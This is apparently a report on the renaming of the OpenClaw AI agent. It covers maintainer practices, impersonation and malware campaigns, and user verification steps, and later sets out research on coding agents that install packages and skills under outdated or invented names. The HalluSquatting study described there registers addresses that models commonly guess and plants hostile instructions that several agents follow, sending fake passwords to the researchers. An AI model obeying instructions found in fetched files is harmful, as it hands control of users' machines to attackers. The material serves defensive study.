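| Neutral notice page | They read the new name and address | They fail, and the page explains why | The page can deny any connection |

The notice page looks like the best compromise. The trademark owner would hold the domain and host a page, without logos or download buttons, that gives the project's new name and address and states that the two parties have no connection. Install scripts at the old address should fail rather than redirect, since a script that keeps working leaves its users dependent on a domain the project no longer controls. The owner would have to host one page and keep paying the yearly registration fee, because a lapsed domain would be worse than a page that no longer loads.

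Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will agree to a transition period. Anthropic says in its lawsuit against Abnormal that it offered the company time to make the change, according to Noqta. Axios reports that Anthropic first contacted Abnormal shortly after the company's 2025 redesign and sent a formal demand that November. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the lawsuit is about a logo, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would accept for a domain. A maintainer should ask for the notice page in the first reply to the trademark owner, while relations are still friendly and before agreeing to a date.

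If the owner refuses, the maintainer can still put the notice elsewhere. OpenClaw's announcement says the project used to be called "Clawd", and the page is still up, so Anthropic seems to tolerate a plain statement of history. The dispute also didn't cover `molt.bot`, so the project can keep a redirect there for as long as it pays for the domain.

### Retiring the old package name

An old package name is easier to keep than an old domain, because the maintainer can leave the package where it is and change what it does. OpenClaw's code included a small package called `moltbot` to keep the old name working. It provided a `moltbot` command and listed `openclaw` as a dependency, so anyone who installed it would get the new program and could still type the old command. It is unclear whether the project ever published the package on npm, since strangers had taken the name.

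A pointer like this works so smoothly that users have no reason to switch to the new name, much like a GitHub redirect. It can also leave them on an old version. The `moltbot` package depended on `openclaw` at `workspace:*`, which pnpm, the project's build tool, replaces with the exact current version number at publication. People who install the old name will therefore miss later security fixes unless the maintainers republish the pointer with every release or specify a range of versions instead of a single one.

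The Python package `sklearn` shows how to close down an old name gradually. The machine-learning library scikit-learn is listed on PyPI as `scikit-learn`, but programmers import it in their code as `sklearn`, so many tried to install it under that name. The library's maintainers held `sklearn` on PyPI to keep attackers from taking it, and for years the package installed the real library. In December 2022 they began making the installation fail on a published schedule, at first for a few minutes of each hour and later for longer, with an error message that named the right package. Since December 2023 the installation has failed every time unless the user switches the error off.

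Short failures of this kind reach people who never read warnings, because someone will eventually look at the error message if an automated build breaks now and then. The interruptions do little harm, since running the build again a few minutes later usually works. The maintainers also kept the name after the package stopped being useful. The developer of `pingdomv3` deleted the project instead, and an attacker took the name.

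An npm package can't copy the `sklearn` method exactly, because `sklearn` fails during installation and npm no longer runs install scripts by default. Instead, the old command can stop working in stages. For the first few months, it starts the new program and prints a warning. It then fails to start for part of each hour, and eventually it only prints the new name and exits. Because an agent may be running unattended jobs, the schedule should be slow, and the warnings should also appear in the chat app where the owner talks to the agent.

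### A checklist for maintainers

The steps below are for a maintainer who has at least a few days. If a trademark owner allows less time, step 2 is the one to prioritize, because the maintainer can fix problems with most of the other steps later.

1. Make an inventory. List every account, package, domain, folder, command and background service that uses the old name, along with who controls it. Mark the names that should stay as they are, including those in changelogs and incident histories. Write down the exact account to rename on each service. This prevents half-finished renames like ClawdHub's, and mistakes like the one with `steipete`.

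2. Reserve the new name everywhere. First search for trademarks that sound similar as well as for exact matches. Then register the names in one sitting, including a placeholder for the main npm package, since secrecy matters only until the last name is safe. Where a service allows it, open a new account and leave the old one in place, because renaming an account releases its old name. On GitHub, for example, a maintainer can transfer the repository to a new organisation and keep the old organisation, and GitHub will redirect the old address. This prevents the losses on X and npm.

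3. Publish under the new name. Finish and test the code before changing any public account, and sign the release with the same key as before, so that installed copies accept it. Leave out unrelated changes that could break things. This prevents a period in which the accounts and the code disagree, and it makes faults in the rename easier to find.

4. Keep the old package as a pointer. Let it install current versions of the new one, add a deprecation warning, and announce the date on which it will begin to fail. Never delete it. This prevents a stranger from sending malicious code to people who still use the old install command.

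5. Migrate settings automatically. OpenClaw's first release under its new name looked for the old settings and moved them, and its `doctor` command dealt with leftovers. The new version should also tell the user what it moved and, once everything works, offer to delete any remaining copy. This prevents users from losing their logins. It also keeps them from leaving a forgotten folder of unencrypted passwords and keys on the computer.

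6. Announce the change through channels that users already trust. These include the README, a message inside the program, the old package's warning, and a maintainer's personal account if its name hasn't changed. Steinberger used his own X account to tell people that `@moltbot` was the real handle, that about twenty others were scams, and that updates would work as before. A press release is a poor choice, because anyone can pay for one: 24-7PressRelease's *From Viral Phenomenon to AI Powerhouse* (2026) gave the new official site as `moltbot.you`, while the project's documentation was at `docs.molt.bot`. This step prevents users from learning about the rename from an impostor.

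7. Monitor the old names for at least a year. Run the old install command on a clean machine every week and check what arrives. Renew the old domains and the email addresses behind each account. Follow the old package's download count, which shows how many people still depend on it and when the pointer can safely begin to fail. This prevents a takeover from going unnoticed after the maintainers have stopped using the old name themselves.

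## Telling the real project from impersonators after a rename

On 28 January 2026, someone who had heard of Clawdbot but never installed it had to work out whether Moltbot was the same program and which sites using either name belonged to the project. People usually rely on a name they remember, a bookmark, a high search ranking or a large number of GitHub stars. A rename makes all of these less reliable, some more than others.

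After a rename, the name people remember is the least reliable guide to the project, because it now leads to whoever has picked it up. Bookmarks to the old GitHub repository still worked, but those to the old "clawd" domains would soon fail. Search rank is little help at first, because the genuine site's new domain has no history and may rank no higher than a copy registered the same day. The star count on GitHub remains meaningful because stars move with the repository, but a count displayed on another website could be made up.

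A rename also makes the usual warning signs look normal. A domain registered this week, an unfamiliar logo and a new account would ordinarily make a careful person suspicious, but the genuine Moltbot also had a new name and new addresses. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* argues that each name change gave attackers another chance to impersonate the software convincingly. That is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the effect, and OpenClaw's extreme popularity could also explain most of the fakes from those weeks.

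### The Moltbot clone

Two days after the first rename, Malwarebytes described three domains (`moltbot.you`, `clawbot.ai` and `clawdbot.you`) and a GitHub repository, `gstarwd/clawbot`, that posed as the project. Their names used the new name, the old name and a misspelling of the old name, so people searching for any of the three could end up at a fake.

The website closely resembled the real one, with download buttons, tutorials and answers to common questions. It also warned visitors about fake crypto tokens. Its metadata, the hidden text that search engines read, named Peter Steinberger as the author and linked to his real GitHub and X profiles. The page advertised more than 61,500 GitHub stars, a figure copied from the real repository, but its "View on GitHub" links led to the clone, which had almost none. Other links led to the genuine documentation or program files, so a visitor who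 tested one or two links could easily have picked those and concluded that the site was real.

Malwarebytes' investigator then read through the cloned code. He found no malicious install scripts, no theft of passwords or keys, no hidden or disguised code and no suspicious network activity. The clone worked the same way as the real agent.

He concluded that whoever built the clone was preparing a supply chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust. In his account, a user installs the clone and gives it API keys and access to chat accounts. A routine update later adds malicious code that can take the keys, read the conversations and run commands on the computer.

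This is a prediction. Malwarebytes documented the false authorship, the borrowed stars and the misleading links, but it did not observe a malicious update. The fake installers that security companies traced in the following months came from other GitHub accounts. The site's owner may instead want to make money by selling advertising, hosting or the domain itself, which is worth more if it ranks well for a famous name. The press release that gave `moltbot.you` as the official site would help with any of these plans. ACCESS Newswire's *Moltbot AI* (2026), another press release from that week, is written as if by the project ("we have emerged as Moltbot AI") and invites readers to set up their own agent at `moltbotai.online`, which looks more like an attempt to find customers than preparation for an attack.

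Still, the clean code is poor evidence of good intentions, because an audit covers the files as they were on one day. When a user runs `git pull`, Git downloads whatever the repository's owner has published since. (Malwarebytes also mentions `npm update`, which would matter if the attacker controlled the npm package or one of its dependencies.) Users of the genuine project also have to trust whoever writes the next version, but the people behind this repository had lied about who they were.

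The pattern Malwarebytes feared has happened with the Python package `pingdomv3`, where the attacker who took over the package also started with unchanged code. A user who finds they have installed a clean clone should therefore reinstall from the real repository and replace every key the clone has held, even if nothing seems wrong.

The rename very probably helped this fake. `moltbot.you` could only attract people who had just learned the new name, and the other two domains caught those still using the old name.

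### The extension, the token and the skills

Other impersonators did harm straight away. On 27 January the security company Aikido flagged a VS Code extension called "ClawdBot Agent". Eriksen (2026) explains in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* that the project had never published an official extension, so the attackers claimed the name first. The extension worked as an AI coding assistant and supported seven AI providers, so its users had no reason to complain.

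Each time VS Code started on a Windows computer, the extension also downloaded and ran ScreenConnect, a genuine program that IT departments use to control computers remotely. The attackers had configured their copy to connect to their own server. The program had valid signatures and its file was named `Code.exe`, like VS Code's, so even a developer who checked the list of running programs would probably have missed it. Microsoft removed the extension quickly after Aikido's report. It had been installed 21 times, according to Kumar (2026) in *ClawdBot VS Code Trojan Analysis and OpenClaw Security Risks*.

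Aikido found the extension on the day of the first rename. It used the old name, and somebody must have built it earlier, so the project's popularity is enough to explain it without the rename. The confusion over names did affect the warnings, though. TechRadar told its readers that the extension used the name Moltbot, so they would have looked for the wrong one.

Strangers created a cryptocurrency called CLAWD and promoted it as if it belonged to the project. According to MEXC's *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash*, the token's market value reached about $16 million, then fell from roughly $8 million to under $800,000 after Steinberger publicly denied any connection. Traders lost money, but far less than those figures suggest, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens.

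Steinberger made his denial after days of messages from crypto traders, so the coins must have appeared before the rename. The rename then gave the promoters his old handles, which were better than a lookalike name. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* (2026) says the handles let them reach the project's more than 60,000 followers. That is probably wrong, since followers on X stay with an account when its handle changes. The promoters more likely reached people who searched for `@clawdbot` or clicked on it in an old post.

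Steinberger also told Okoth that token promoters had invaded the project community's Discord chat server, ignored its rules and made his X account almost unusable (*ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand*, 2026). Users unsure which Moltbot was real would have gone to those two places to ask.

The malicious skills were by far the largest campaign. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 of them on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The security company Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and a human researcher confirmed its findings. They identified 341 malicious skills (12%), of which 335 seemed to come from one group. By 16 February the count was 824 out of more than 10,700 skills. Unit 42 (2026)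 cites a higher early estimate from Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious.

A typical malicious skill had professional-looking instructions that listed a program called `openclaw-agent` among the prerequisites, which the user had to download separately. On Windows, this program recorded what the user typed. It came in a password-protected ZIP file because antivirus scanners can't read the contents of one. On a Mac, the user pasted a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out for stealing passwords and crypto wallets.

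Only 29 of the 341 skills imitated the name of the ClawHub tool. The largest groups were presented as crypto tools (111) and YouTube utilities (57), which would have attracted people whatever the agent was called. The rename may have made `openclaw-agent` a little more believable, since few users could have known within days of the change which companion programs the project had. But open publishing and a fast-growing audience explain most of this campaign. OpenClaw's developers admitted that they couldn't review so many submissions in time. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills in June 2026, months after the last rename.

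### Later installers and copycat sites

Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* (2026) provides the clearest sign of an attacker following the renames. Between 2 and 10 February, a GitHub organisation called `openclaw-installer` offered a fake Windows installer that stole passwords and let criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Bing's AI answer recommended it first for the search "OpenClaw Windows".

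The account behind it had done nothing in public since joining GitHub in September 2025. On 30 January, the day OpenClaw got its name, the account advertised a project called `openclaw-trading-assistant` on the real repository's discussion page. The project belonged to an organisation named `molt-bot`. The attacker had apparently prepared for the earlier name and switched to the new one within hours.

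Huntress also found that the method was older than the renames. A similar account had been offering a fake installer for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, since December 2025. Another imitated SimpleClaw. The day after GitHub removed `openclaw-installer`, a replacement appeared under the organisation name `install-openclaw`. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* attributes the whole campaign to popularity.

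Impostors kept using the old name for at least a month after the rename. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a near-perfect copy of the official website at `app-clawbot.org`, a domain registered on 3 February, after the project had dropped both earlier names. The site was still online on 2 March, when it displayed instructions to paste in a command that installed a password stealer. Whoever chose the domain must have expected people to keep searching for "Clawbot", so the rename probably helped the impostor. Intel 471 also found an advertisement on X, with more than a million views, for an agent called Clearl AI. Its website also spread malware, but it copied OpenClaw's design under a different brand, so it didn't rely on any of the project's three names.

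The fakes from March onwards mostly used the current name, and the two campaigns described here did not gain anything obvious from the renames. OX Security's *OpenClaw Developers Targeted in Crypto-Wallet Phishing Attack* describes messages on GitHub that promised developers $5,000 in CLAW tokens. They linked to a copy of `openclaw.ai` with one extra button, which connected the visitor's crypto wallet so that the attacker could empty it. OX Security knew of no confirmed victims. Netskope's *OpenClaw’s Hologram* (2026) traces `openclaw-installer.com`, registered on 9 March, to the developer of the malware that Huntress had found. The attacker deliberately made the installer file 130 megabytes, too large for many automated scanners.

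Products that never changed their names attract the same attacks. Trend Micro (2026) found fake downloads of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within 24 hours of an accidental leak of its source code on 31 March. The downloads, named `ClaudeCode_x64.7z`, delivered the same two malicious programs as the fake OpenClaw installer, which came in an archive containing `OpenClaw_x64.exe`. In August, TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reported fake pages for OpenAI's coding agent. In October, *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described another campaign against Claude Code users.

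Popularity is enough to attract impersonators, and a rename makes the problem worse in two ways. Like a leak or a big release, it makes news and sends many people to search engines at once. Unlike those events, it also takes away the name people would have used to check what they found. None of these investigations compared the number of victims with and without a rename, so the size of the second effect is unknown.

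### How a user can check

The steps below are for someone who has heard that an agent has a new name and wants to install or update it.

1. Start from a source that predates the rename. This could be the installed program, the old GitHub address or a maintainer's account that the user already followed. New users can look for an older article that links to the repository, since GitHub will usually redirect the link. It's best to compare two such sources, because strangers briefly held both `@clawdbot` and Steinberger's personal GitHub account.

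2. Follow links outward from that source. Anyone can link to Steinberger's profile, but only someone in control of the profile can link from it.

3. Read the owner's name in the GitHub address, which is the part before the slash. The real repository is `openclaw/openclaw`. An organisation called `openclaw-installer` sounds official, but anyone could have registered that name.

4. Open the repository's own page and look at its stars, its past discussions and the age of the owner's account. Copying a repository with Git also copies its history, including the real developers' names, so a long list of edits by Steinberger proves nothing. Stars and discussions don't come along with the copy.

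5. Look up add-ons in the project's documentation. If the documentation doesn't mention an official VS Code extension, assume that a stranger made it.

6. Check who signed a download, and whether that is the expected developer. A valid signature alone means little. The fake extension installed properly signed software, and Ticong (2026), in *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware*, reports a campaign in October that also used signed files.

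7. Read any command before running it. OpenClaw's real website also tells people to paste a command into the terminal, so a ban on pasting would rule out the genuine installer. On 4 February the fake at `app-clawbot.org` showed a command in the same place. What differs is the web address inside the command, which should belong to the project. A password-protected ZIP file or an extra "required" program is a good reason to stop.

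8. If the sources disagree, wait. Someone with a working installation usually loses little by staying on it for a few days, unless the update fixes a serious security flaw.

Here is how the Malwarebytes clone would have done on 29 January, when the real repository was `moltbot/moltbot`.

| Check | What the user finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the domain match the new name? | `moltbot.you` contains it exactly | Passes misleadingly |
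| Does the site name the right developer? | Yes, with links to his real profiles | Passes misleadingly |
| Does the site show many stars? | More than 61,500, copied from the real project | Passes misleadingly |
| Do its links work? | Some lead to the genuine documentation | Passes misleadingly |
| Is the code free of malware? | Yes, on the day of the audit | Passes misleadingly |
| Who owns the repository? | `gstarwd` | Fails |
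| How many stars does GitHub show? | Almost none, but the number was rising | Fails, though less clearly each day |
| Where does the old GitHub address lead? | To `moltbot/moltbot` | Fails, because the clone is somewhere else |

The clone passes every check of content, which anyone can copy, but fails checks that depend on controlling a particular account or address. A user in a hurry will mostly check content, since that takes only a glance at the page. Step 3 is about as quick and would have been enough to expose this clone.

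Search engines and AI assistants are poor substitutes for these steps. Bing's AI recommended the fake installer, even though a careful reader could have seen that the installer's Mac instructions fetched a program from an unrelated GitHub organisation called `puppeteerrr`. TechRadar reported that some malicious skills also reached ClawHub's front page.

### When the genuine change looks like an attack

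Users can also make the opposite mistake and take a real change for malware. In June 2024 the US government banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That September Kaspersky announced that its US customers, about one million people, would move to UltraAV, a brand owned by Pango Group. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* reports that on 19 September an update removed Kaspersky's software from customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV with no notice on the screen.

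To users, the switch looked like a typical malware infection. Kaspersky had disappeared overnight, and UltraAV, a program they had never heard of, was running instead. Some users said UltraAV came back after they removed it and restarted the computer. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* quotes one user who "nearly had a heart attack", and Techzine (2024) also reports that customers at first feared for their systems.

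Both companies replied that they had emailed every customer with a valid address, but many people had missed or ignored the email. Pango Group said the automatic switch was meant to avoid leaving anyone unprotected, a fair concern with antivirus software. UltraAV told customers on its website that "No action is required", and Kaspersky's support staff had no instructions for customers who asked how to remove the new program.

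UltraAV would have passed most of the checks above. The update came from Kaspersky's own software, and both companies had described the move in public. But customers had no chance to agree to it. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, pointed out that Kaspersky had had total control of their machines all along. The switch made that control visible, and many customers said on forums that they had already moved to another product. Those posts came from people angry enough to complain, so they don't show how other customers felt.

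A message inside the old program, a week or two earlier, would have prevented much of the alarm. It could have named the new product, explained the reason and offered a choice between switching and uninstalling. It would also have reached people who don't read company emails, and an impersonator can't easily copy it. The maintainers of a renamed agent can do the same. Otherwise, users have to work out for themselves whether an unexpected new name is an attack. Some will remove the real program, and others will learn to accept whatever appears on their computer.

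## AI assistants that install software under old or guessed names

The checks a user can make after a rename all depend on somebody reading the address before the download starts. People who ask a coding assistant to install a program often give only its name. The assistant works out the address, downloads the files and may run them. If it gets the address wrong, the software comes from whoever controls the address it used.

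A language model learns names from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a project changes its name later, the model's training data contains only the old one. The model will usually still answer if asked about the new name, because it generates likely text and doesn't look anything up unless it uses a search tool. The answer may contain an identifier the project no longer uses, or an invented one. An agent can install software under either name without a person checking, and then follow whatever instructions it finds in the files.

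### Outdated names and versions

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) attributes outdated suggestions to training text that mixes old code with new. It cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls in GPT-3.5's code used deprecated functions.

Agents built on models much newer than GPT-3.5 still make this kind of mistake with version numbers. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In runs where the agent added the expected package, Opus chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. Both did so every time in GitHub Actions, which has no install command to look up the latest release. On npm and PyPI, which have such commands, neither agent chose an outdated version.

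The study concerned versions, not names, but one run shows how a model can reject a genuine change. DeepSeek looked up a MySQL package and found that the latest release was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Old names also stay in demand for years. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that `sklearn`, the retired name of scikit-learn on PyPI, had 1.77 million downloads in June 2026, two and a half years after every attempt to install it began to fail. Nobody knows how many of those downloads came from agents, but models do confuse names like this. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that every model it tested wrote `cv2`, the name programmers use to import the package, instead of the package name `opencv-python`.

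### Invented package and skill names

Slopsquatting means registering package names that models invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The best-known measurement of invented package names, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

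Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same questions. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8% and was no longer an outlier, but the lowest rate had hardly changed since 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the study. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names. Those names were not registered more often than the rest, but the comparison could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

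Well-known packages carry less risk. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used Celery, a popular Python package, without naming the package in its instructions. All seven worked out the right name in every run.

Invented names are more common among skills. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 requests for a skill to 12 combinations of models and agents. Depending on the combination, 6.5% to 62.0% of the distinct names it suggested matched no skill in the directories or on GitHub. These rates count each name once and leave out the many requests that produced no name, so they don't show how often a user would get a bad answer. Claude Code, for example, declined to recommend anything 90.9% of the time.

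The common format for skills dates from December 2025, after most of these models' training cutoffs. That explains part of the problem, but Claude Opus 4.7, which had a later cutoff, still invented 36.7% of the skill names it gave. Web search didn't solve the problem either, because searching for a plausible phrase about editing files finds plenty of pages but no evidence that a skill of that name exists.

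### The HalluSquatting study

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) traced how a wrong name can lead to a hijacked computer. In an attack they call HalluSquatting, an attacker finds the wrong address that models tend to give for a popular project, registers it and leaves instructions for agents there. One registration could compromise many machines.

Researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They gave each model only a GitHub project's name and asked for the command to download it, so the model had to supply the owner, and repeated this 100 times for each of 15 projects. The models were wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. They got a project right only if it was older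 than their training cutoff.

Different models often made the same mistake of using the project's name as the owner's name. For two of the ten newer projects, this led all six models to the same wrong address. Most other errors were less consistent. Of the 1,616 distinct addresses collected, only 18 were both free to register and given by more than one model. Still, 27% of all answers about the newer projects pointed to an owner name that nobody held.

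In one set of tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the agent searched the web first, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. Yuan and colleagues probably saw less benefit from search because their users described a need, whereas the users in these tests gave a project's exact name, which a search engine can find.

Whether an agent searched depended on the agent, the model and the wording of the request. Gemini CLI rarely searched, and 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually skipped the search and was wrong 71.5% of the time. Updates to the agent also helped. A January 2026 version of Cursor CLI was wrong in most runs when asked directly to download one project, while an April version using the same model was wrong in about 6% of runs.

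For the full attack, the researchers chose `librepods`, which lets people use Apple's AirPods with other companies' devices. Four of the six models had given the same wrong owner for it in 76% to 87% of answers. The researchers registered that owner name, uploaded a harmless copy of the project and asked six coding assistants to download `librepods`. They then tested whether the assistants would follow hostile instructions in the files, such as running a script that sent fake passwords to the researchers. The ethics section says they added these instructions only on their own machine, but the description of the experiment says the instructions were briefly in the public repository.

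They ran a similar test with skills on ClawHub, using OpenClaw and two smaller agents that can install the same skills. The table's last column gives the combined rate for fetching the copy and then carrying out the instructions. The ranges cover two types of attack, one that ran a script and one that misused the agent's own tools.

| Agent | Model | Fetched the researchers' copy | Attack succeeded |
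|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40–100% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
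| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The errors with skills had a different cause, which a later training cutoff wouldn't fix. ClawHub gives each skill a display name for people and an often very different identifier for installation. Agents built the identifier from the display name, sometimes dropping a word. In 40 attempts with four models to install ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, OpenClaw never chose the right identifier, and in 38 it chose the same unregistered one. The researchers trace the dropped word to ClawHub's own installation guide, which agents read before each install. Without the guide, none of the models they tested produced that identifier.

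In 127 of 140 attempts across 14 skills, OpenClaw chose an identifier that a stranger could register. The researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause trouble, so this rate does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. For the tests, they registered these identifiers with working copies of the real skills, so that anyone who installed one by accident would get the skill they wanted. They removed the registrations afterwards.

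### Renamed projects

One project in the study by Spira and colleagues changed its name partway through, from `oh-my-opencode` to `oh-my-openagent`. They left the affected results out of their averages and did not test the effect of renames.

The claim that renames cause such errors is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A model that has never seen a project's new name will probably guess its address about as badly as it would for a new project. But a renamed project also has an old address, which the model may know. In 100 answers about `oh-my-opencode`, Gemini CLI gave the real owner and the old project name 68 times. A rename may therefore lead to fewer invented addresses and more outdated ones, which GitHub normally redirects until a stranger takes them over.

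OpenClaw is probably lucky here, because its code is at `openclaw/openclaw`, the path a model would produce by using the project's name as the owner's. A project under its developer's personal account doesn't have this protection, so its maintainer should also reserve the GitHub account that matches the new project name and link from it to the real repository.

Researchers could test the inference by taking perhaps 50 projects that changed their names after a model's training cutoff and matching each with a project of similar age and popularity that kept its name. They would ask several agents to install each project, using both the old and new names for the renamed ones, with web search on and off. The agents would print the address instead of downloading anything. The researchers would sort the addresses into current, old but redirected, old and open to registration, and invented. If the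 renamed projects produced more addresses that a stranger could register, the rename would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with models trained after the renames would show how long the effect lasts.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the registry before installing | Extra requests, and a checking tool to maintain | A stranger's package also exists, so it can pass |
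| Fix versions and sources in advance | Someone has to find the right source and keep the versions current | Old flaws remain until someone updates |
| Require approval for a first install | Interruptions, and unattended jobs have to wait | People may approve a plausible wrong name |
| Have registries reserve commonly guessed names | Staff have to collect names and settle disputes | Most invented names are too rare to predict |

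A lookup works best when the agent can't skip it. Spira and colleagues suggest building a search into the download tool. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks each package an agent is about to add and rejects it if it is outdated or missing from the registry. With YUL, the agents ended up with the latest release in 93% to 96% of the runs where they had first chosen an old one. Asking the model to check its own answer can't replace a lookup. When Yuan and colleagues asked models whether skill names they had produced were real, the models were about as accurate as random guessing.

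A package can exist and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. When researchers searched in English for three ClawHub skills with Chinese documentation, their own copy came up first and the real skill wasn't in the top ten. Yuan and colleagues gave models a list of real skills to choose from, which cut invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but no model picked the right skill more than 16% of the time.

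A better check also looks at where a package comes from and how old it is. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one that runs before Python's installer. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tried and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. But they designed it with those attacks in mind, and it doesn't cover other ways of installing Python packages.

Giving the agent the full GitHub address removes the guess that HalluSquatting depends on. Companies should also keep the list of permitted registries where the agent can't change it. Bagmar and Saraf found that agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but most agents installed from an untrusted registry if the project's instructions told them to.

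Pinning a package to one version conflicts with YUL's approach, which always requests the latest release. In the `pingdomv3` takeover, the latest release was the malicious one, while a request for the author's original version would have failed. But pinning can also keep a known flaw in place for months. A reasonable compromise is to pin versions, wait a few days before accepting ordinary updates, and accept security fixes immediately.

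Requiring approval lets a person check each install, but none of these studies measured how often people would spot a wrong name. According to Yuan and colleagues, the approval message often shows only the skill's name, the part most likely to look right. The message should also show the owner, the age of the account and the number of downloads. Asking only at the first install from each source would reduce interruptions, and people might then read the message.

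Registries disagree about whether they should reserve names. GitHub told Spira and colleagues that letting people create repositories under available names was expected behaviour and not a security risk. ClawHub said it was considering reserving risky names and checking new ones for near matches. PyPI already blocks some names, but 41 of the more than 100 names Churilov reported to it were still open. Spira and colleagues suggest letting only one owner use each repository name, but this would be too strict for GitHub because forks usually keep the original project's name.

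Registries can stop the most common guesses by reserving those names. In a repeated test by Yuan and colleagues, the 500 most frequent invented names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. But 92.8% of the invented names they found came from only one combination of model and agent, so no registry could reserve them all. Renamed projects are easier to protect because their maintainers know which names they used before. A registry could reserve those names for the project and direct agents to the current name.

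## Finding a renamed agent on computers and networks

Employees can install an agent, or have a coding assistant install it, without telling their company's security team. To find every copy, a defender has to search for each name the agent has had, because a copy installed in January keeps its January name until somebody updates it.

Many companies run monitoring software on their computers. It records each program that starts, the program that started it (its parent) and the command line, which is the full text of the command, including file paths and options. Detection rules search these records. Some copies of an agent also serve a web page on the public internet, where anyone can search for it.

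### Elastic's rule, line by line

Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, published a detection rule called Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* on 2 February 2026, three days after the agent's last rename. Every five minutes the rule searches the last nine minutes of records for an event that meets four conditions:

1. The event type is `start`, which means that a program has just started.
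2. The parent is called `node` or `node.exe`. This is Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and OpenClaw runs on it.
3. The parent's command line matches `*openclaw*`, `*moltbot*` or `*clawdbot*`. An asterisk stands for any text, so the name can be anywhere in the line, including in a folder path.
4. The new program is one of fifteen that attackers often misuse, such as `bash`, `powershell.exe`, `curl` and `chmod`.

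When installed through npm, the agent runs as `node`, with a path such as `/usr/lib/node_modules/openclaw/` in its command line. If an employee asks it to download a file and it starts `curl` to do so, all four conditions hold and the rule raises an alert, whether or not the download is harmful.

Only the parent's command line identifies the agent. If Elastic had listed only `openclaw`, the rule would miss a copy installed on 20 January and never updated, because that copy runs from a folder called `clawdbot`. With only `clawdbot` listed, the rule would have stopped matching on each computer once its owner updated, and that computer would have looked to the defender like one without the agent.

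Even with three names, the rule misses some copies of the agent. It omits the earlier name Clawdis. It requires Node.js, so it can't match ZeroClaw, which Spira and colleagues describe as a rewrite in the programming language Rust. It also misses forks with completely new names, and copies that only read files and send messages without starting any of the fifteen programs. Because the rule is meant to catch risky activity, it is a poor way to count installations.

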